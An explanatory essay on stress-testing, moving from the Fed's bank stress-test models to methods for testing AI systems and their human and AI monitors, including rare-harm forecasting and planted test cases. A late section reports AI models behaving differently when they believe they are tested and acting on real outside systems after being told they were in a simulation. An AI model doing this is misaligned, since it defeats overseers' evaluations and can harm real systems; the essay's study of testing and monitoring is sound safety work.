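Barr's main objection to publishing the models is that banks will exploit the errors in them. Suppose the Fed's model predicts a 2% loss on a type of loan that would really lose 6% in a crisis. A bank that moves $10 billion into these loans adds $200 million to its losses in the test but $600 million to its real losses in a crisis. While the models are secret, banks can't easily find such errors, and mistakes in different directions may partly cancel out. Once the models are published, every bank has a reason to buy the same assets, those whose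 losses the models underestimate. Barr also expects banks to neglect their own risk models and rely on the Fed's, a "model monoculture" in which they would all miss the same dangers.

Barr predicted that public comments will also push requirements down, because banks will complain when a model overestimates their losses and stay silent when it underestimates them. He calculated that the proposed changes to three groups of models would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 and 2025 tests by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. According to the proposal, changes to the income model would largely offset this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new income model relies partly on the banks' own estimates.

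The case of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac supports some of these fears. The law required OFHEO to publish its entire model, and Frame and colleagues suggest that this made changes cumbersome and may explain why OFHEO never updated it. An earlier version of their work, *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (2013), presents the episode as a lesson for the Fed. Publication didn't lead outside experts to fix the model in time, although it later allowed Frame and colleagues to show what was wrong.

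OFHEO is only one case, and it is better evidence that disclosure can keep a model from being updated than that banks will game one. The Fed plans to review its scenarios and major model changes every year, which could prevent OFHEO's mistake if the reviews lead to real updates. Barr notes that the Fed acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but didn't estimate by how much. The Fed should have included that estimate because the rule could weaken the test.

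The Fed could publish its models but keep each year's scenario secret until it had recorded the banks' assets. Outsiders could still check the equations, and banks would find it harder to prepare for one particular recession. But banks could still exploit a model that underestimated losses in every recession.

Barr has proposed separating capital requirements from the test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, similarly wants supervisors to use the tests flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks would then gain less by gaming a test, and supervisors could try scenarios not agreed in advance. But supervisors would need to persuade or order banks to fix any problems, which is hardest when the banks are profitable and their records look excellent.

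## How can AI systems and their overseers be stress-tested?

Supervisors can't cause a recession to test a bank, so they model how one would affect it. Developers can test an AI system directly by giving it the information that was available before a past crisis, running it through simulated crises, or searching for conditions that make it fail. These tests can include far more difficult cases than a record from a calm period does, but they can also make a system look safer than it is.

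### Replaying past crises

Researchers can test an AI forecaster by giving it economic data from 2007 and checking whether it predicts the recession. This is a fair test of an ordinary statistical model, because economists can refit the model using only data up to that date. But a large language model's training data usually includes accounts of the recession. Researchers often try to solve this problem by telling the model to ignore any information from after a certain date.

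Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, checked whether models follow that instruction. They gave three language models the latest American interest rate, growth and inflation figures for a past date and asked for forecasts one year ahead. They told the models to use no other knowledge from the three years before that date or from any time after it. They then repeated the request with the same figures and limit on knowledge, but told the models that it was February 2030. A model that obeyed the limit should give much the same forecasts both times.

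The researchers ran this test on 80 dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version. All three models failed it for all three indicators. The gaps were most noticeable around the 2007–09 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Given the November 2008 figures, every model forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates when it had the true date, usually because it treated the figures as the start of a recession.

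The models' explanations often hid this. DeepSeek-V3.1 argued sensibly from the low interest rate to a coming recession, sometimes without mentioning the events of 2008. When the same figures were dated 2030, it treated inflation as the bigger risk.

This doesn't prove that the models used knowledge of what happened in 2009. A human forecaster in November 2008 would also have known about the financial crisis, and most of the outside knowledge in the models' answers came from before the forecast date. A second version of the test allowed knowledge up to the forecast date, as an ordinary replay does. The models failed this version too, and in one forecast dated August 2008, a model cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. Models may also react to the date itself, but when Eliseev and Seleznev compared different future dates, they mostly found much smaller differences.

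Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence of hindsight in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting contests. The models did much better on questions settled before their training ended, and telling them to ignore later knowledge closed only 48% of that gap. On questions settled in late 2024, whose answers were probably in DeepSeek-V3.2's training data but not in GPT-5.1's, DeepSeek had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204 (lower is better). GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions whose answers neither model could have known.

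The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics. Li and colleagues suggest that models find it harder to set aside heavily covered events. If so, memory will distort a replay most at major turning points, because few events have received more coverage than the 2008 crisis and the pandemic. Doing well in replays of those two crises is therefore weak evidence that a model could predict the next one.

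Researchers have tried several ways to keep hindsight out of these tests. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that hiding companies' names removes some cues but leaves subtler ones. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a series of models from scratch, each only on text from before a fixed date. This removes hindsight, but the models are small, so their results are weak evidence of how a leading model would perform.

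Another approach is to replay only the very recent past. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) asks 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, after every tested model's training data ended, and lets the models search only for material published before that date. On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than if they had always answered 50%. This test is much fairer, but it can include a crisis only if one has happened since the models' training ended.

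Live tests have the same limitation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the best AI models were probably as accurate as superforecasters on live questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores came from a single round in 2024. Either way, the comparison covers only the events of a short period. Zhao and colleagues accept that their live test of economic estimates includes few releases, because the models could rely on memory for older ones.

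### Simulated histories

Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) deal with the shortage of crises by simulating worlds in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They run a computer game or a disease model up to a certain point, write a report on its state and ask 24 AI models what will happen next. They then restart the world from the same point 1,000 times with different random events. If a disaster happens in 15 of the 1,000 runs, its true probability was about 1.5%. The AI models can't have memorised the outcome, and their scores don't depend on whether a rare event happened to occur in a single run.

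In a city simulator based on SimCity, 940 of the questions were about events with a true probability of 5% or less. Their average true probability was 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. The more capable models overestimated less, but none of the 24 did better than always forecasting 5%.

The choice of questions probably explains part of this. The researchers picked events whose true probability was low, but forecasters couldn't see that probability. Suppose two cities look identical in the report, but a disaster has a 1% chance in one and a 9% chance in the other. A sensible forecaster would say 5% for both, and would look too pessimistic if only the first city were scored. This can't explain everything, because eight of the models also did worse than a simple base rate from the other cities, and that base rate had the same disadvantage.

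But the models underestimated how far quantities could rise. In a strategy game, they gave a level that the outcome should exceed at most 25% of the time, yet in forecasts 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded it 56% of the time. In forecasts of historical American measles outbreaks 20 weeks ahead, the figure was 82%. A model can therefore overestimate the chance of a named disaster and still badly underestimate how far an epidemic will spread, so a stress test should include both kinds of question.

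Lee and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting available, so the models might have done better with a higher one. The models also received only a short report, while the simulator ran on the full state of the world. But in the disease test without a vaccine, a standard epidemic equation that used only the report beat 17 of the 24 models, so missing information wasn't the only problem.

A simulated world can produce only the crises its rules allow, and this limitation is harder to fix. A model that forecasts fires and plane crashes well in a simulated city may not recognise a bank run.

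### Searching for failures

Random simulations of a reliable system consist mostly of uneventful cases. Testers can use importance sampling to draw dangerous cases more often, and then correct for having done so. Let *N* be the number of tests, *p*(*x*) how often case *x* occurs in use, and *q*(*x*) how often the test draws it. The term 1{failure} is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

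estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) × sum of 1{failure} × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

Suppose one trip in 10,000 meets a road closure, and a driverless car fails in 2% of closures and nowhere else. Its true failure rate is two per million trips, so 1,000 random trips would almost certainly include no failures. If the testers put a closure in half of the 1,000 trips, they should see about ten failures. They then weight each failure by the real closure rate divided by the test rate, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is (1/1,000) × 10 × 0.0002, which is two per million. Random testing would need about five million trips to produce ten failures.

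The testers can also use the same results to estimate the failure rate in a crisis. If one trip in 20 meets a closure after an earthquake, each failure counts for 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and the estimated rate rises to one per thousand. This estimate is right only if closures after an earthquake are no harder to handle than ordinary ones.

Importance sampling can also miss a danger completely. Suppose one trip in 100,000 meets a flooded road, and the car also fails on half of those trips. This adds five failures per million trips, raising the true rate from two to seven. If the tests never include a flood, the estimate stays at two, and running more of the same tests will make it look more precise without correcting the error.

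Researchers have used the method on driverless cars for about a decade. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied it to cars that change lanes in front of an automated one. Later researchers found ways to learn from tests that don't end in a crash. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) scores each run by how close it came to a collision and estimates how often the score would cross a danger threshold.

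The method becomes much less efficient as the number of things that can vary grows, and a long drive involves hundreds of other vehicles. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) therefore let most simulated vehicles drive normally. Only a few made dangerous moves, at chosen moments, and the researchers corrected the results for those moves. This cut the testing needed by several orders of magnitude without biasing the estimated crash rate.

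The researchers justify changing only a few vehicles by noting that crashes involving one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of American crash deaths in 2018. That is a good argument for ordinary crashes, but not for an event like the San Francisco blackout, when many cars got stuck together. They also modeled normal driving on data from dry highways in daylight, so their estimates are unbiased only for those conditions and don't cover ice or fog.

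Adaptive search uses the result of each test to choose the next. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a program that learns, by trial and error, to disturb a simulated system until it fails. The program earns more reward for likely disturbances than for far-fetched ones, so it looks for the most likely route to failure. This is in effect an automated reverse stress test. Lee used it to find near-collisions in simulations of a prototype system that warns aircraft away from each other. Another version looks for cases where one system fails and a second doesn't, which could help a developer check whether an update has made anything worse.

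Koren and Corso (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that if the search finds the most likely failure, no other failure can be more likely. That doesn't limit the total risk, because thousands of less likely failures can add up. The search may also stop at a failure that isn't the most likely one.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the software of a commercial driverless truck. In each simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and sensor errors slightly shifted that vehicle's measured position. They compared random errors with two search methods, each given 1,000 training runs first.

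| Method | Test runs | Share ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based search | 300 | 3.1% |

By the rule of three, the 2,000 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.15% in this situation. The searches showed that the truck could fail and how. Their collision rates do not estimate danger on the road, because the searches were designed to cause collisions. The researchers also set the sensor errors at the limit of what a safety specification would allow, so a truck whose sensors met that specification should be at least as safe as in the simulations.

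Adaptive stress testing found the most collisions, but it wasn't clearly the more useful method because it settled on a single pattern of failure. The diffusion-based search, which learns to generate sets of errors that bring the vehicles close together, found more varied and more likely patterns. It produced only nine collisions, and in four of them the truck couldn't have braked in time whatever its software did, so engineers should study the other five first.

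A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that such methods usually cover a limited part of the possible failures. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driverless-car testing, people in the industry also named situations with many variables as a key limitation of related methods.

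### From a small test to wide use

People send language models billions of queries a day, while a safety test may contain a thousand. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, a million queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one, but a thousand-query test would almost certainly find none.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each test query produces a given harmful behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. This gives them information about a query even when the behaviour doesn't appear. A few queries with unusually high probabilities often account for most of the risk, so the researchers forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

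They do this with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest or smallest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, extremes follow one of a few simple patterns. In the pattern they use, −log(−log *p*) for the worst query, where *p* is its elicitation probability, rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten riskiest test queries and extend it.

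In a simple example, the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Under this pattern, the exponent shrinks by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | Forecast probability for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
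| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% over a wider range of test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries were too low 72% of the time. In a safety test, a forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

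Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses harmful answers worded differently. In a smaller test that counted a wider range of harmful answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would have more than a 50% chance of producing one.

The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking and similar actions in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but 14 points when no test prompt had led the model to choose such an action more than half the time. Developers need a forecast most in that situation, because the test alone would reassure them.

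*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a more efficient way to measure the risk from a single query. The method alters a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, samples answers from that version, and uses importance sampling to estimate how often the original would give them. It matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

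Testing a model with a single answer per request can be misleading. Researchers gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. When they made each request once, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When they made each one 10,000 times, 74% got at least one.

Small changes in wording mattered even more. The researchers had another AI model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. In one example, the worst rewording raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

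Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risks among the rest, with good results. But they split the requests at random, so different wordings of the same request could appear in both groups. The result is therefore good evidence about new wordings of familiar requests, but much weaker evidence about new kinds of request.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their method's main limit is its assumption that queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. They point out that attackers adapt and that users find new purposes for models. The distribution could also change in a crisis. During an epidemic, for example, people may suddenly ask many more questions about dangerous germs, and no line fitted to last month's queries can account for that increase.

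### Testing the overseers

Overseers need testing too, and real problems are usually too rare to provide enough cases. Airport X-ray systems solve this by occasionally inserting an image of a weapon or bomb into a picture of a real bag. If the screener misses it, the system reveals the mistake. Managers can estimate how often screeners miss threats without having to wait for real threats to appear.

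The hospital study that slipped 50 mammograms with cancer into normal screening work used the same idea. Radiologists missed 30% of them, a rate that would have been very hard to get from ordinary records because nobody knows at the time which cancers radiologists have missed. With 50 cases, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%.

Planted cases can also make overseers more alert. Both the bursts of frequent targets that Wolfe and colleagues tried and the run of threats in the airport screening test helped people find more targets afterwards. Neither group was overseeing AI, but regular planted cases would plausibly help people who do.

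A company could test its reviewers and AI monitors by inserting known harmful actions into the work they check. It would have to make sure that a planted action did no harm if everyone missed it. The results would apply only to the kinds of problem planted. In Litvak's test of AI reviewers, the errors that every system missed were all omissions, so a set of planted cases without omissions would not have revealed that weakness.

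Planting one case at a time doesn't show what happens when hundreds arrive together, as they did in the San Francisco blackout, but a surge drill can. A driverless-car company could send its remote staff simulated requests at twice the normal rate, then five times, then ten, until the queue started to grow. The company would learn its staff's limit before a real power failure, without needing any cars on the road.

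There is some evidence from computing that causing failures deliberately helps prepare systems for real ones. Netflix runs a program called Chaos Monkey, which shuts down some of its servers at random while engineers are on duty. In September 2014, Amazon had to restart many of the servers it rents out, including 218 of the more than 2,700 that ran Netflix's main databases. Netflix reported that 22 of those 218 didn't come back, and that its automatic tools replaced them without interrupting the service.

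This is one company's account of one success, so it can't show how Netflix would have done without the drills. The restarts also closely resembled the Chaos Monkey drills. But a similar drill could test a weakness Bainbridge identified, that someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. A company could switch off an AI monitor for an hour during low-risk work and see how long its staff took to notice.

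### When a test isn't like real use

AI models can behave differently when they believe they are being tested. A model that is careful only during tests would pass all of them, and importance sampling wouldn't reveal the problem, because it corrects for how often each case occurs but assumes that the system would act the same way if the case were real.

A model can mistake a real situation for a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes incidents in which Anthropic's models acted on real outside systems after being told that they were in a simulation. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

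Such incidents are a reason to isolate a test well enough that it would be harmless whatever the model believed, and to check the isolation separately. They also show a problem with telling a model that nothing it does is real, since its behaviour may then be little evidence of how careful it would be if it hadn't been told this.

Developers can make tests more like real use by building them from real past tasks and by planting test cases in ordinary work. They can also compare test results with samples of real use. If a model cuts corners in 1% of test tasks but 4% of similar real ones, the test results are a poor guide to how it behaves in real use, whatever the reason for the difference.

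### Preparing for conditions no test covered

Some crises will be unlike anything in a replay, a simulation or a search. A developer can still prepare for them by building in a way to detect that conditions have changed, a safe fallback, and limits on the damage the system can do in the meantime.

The simplest way to detect a change is to count unusual cases. Suppose a system handles 200 cases an hour, and 2% are normally of an unusual kind, so about four arrive each hour. An alarm set to go off at 12 or more in an hour will give a false alarm about once every seven or eight weeks. If the share of unusual cases jumps to 10%, the alarm will go off within the first hour about 98% of the time.

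Those figures assume that cases arrive independently, but real ones often come in clusters, which would cause more false alarms. Counting also can't detect a concept shift, because the cases look the same as before. A bank would discover such a shift among its borrowers only when the payments stopped, so it also needs to track outcomes, though this warning will come later.

For language models, Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among recent queries. This maximum could rise before the model gives a harmful answer, and it would reflect what people are asking now instead of what they asked during testing.

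A warning is useful only if there is something safe to do next. Some programs can just stop, but a self-driving car must be able to get off the road without help. Weather services could fall back on physics-based models if they kept running them alongside AI ones. If the fallback is to hand work to people, there must be enough of them to take it all at once, and they must stay in practice. A company should therefore use its fallback regularly, even when nothing is wrong.

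Limits on use work even if nobody notices that conditions have changed. Suppose a company lets an AI system spend at most $10,000 a day without approval, and staff review its spending every evening. The system can't lose more than $10,000 through that spending before someone looks, however strange the conditions. But 500 copies with that limit each could lose $5 million in a day, and they may all make the same mistake, so the company should set one limit for all of them together. A separate program should enforce it, so the limit doesn't depend on the system that might be failing.

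Limits create extra work in ordinary times, because people have to approve decisions the system would usually have got right. Developers can relax them as evidence builds up, but only for the conditions the evidence covers. A year of good decisions in a calm market is a reason to raise the spending limit for calm markets. The company could automatically restore the old limit when the alarm for unusual cases goes off.
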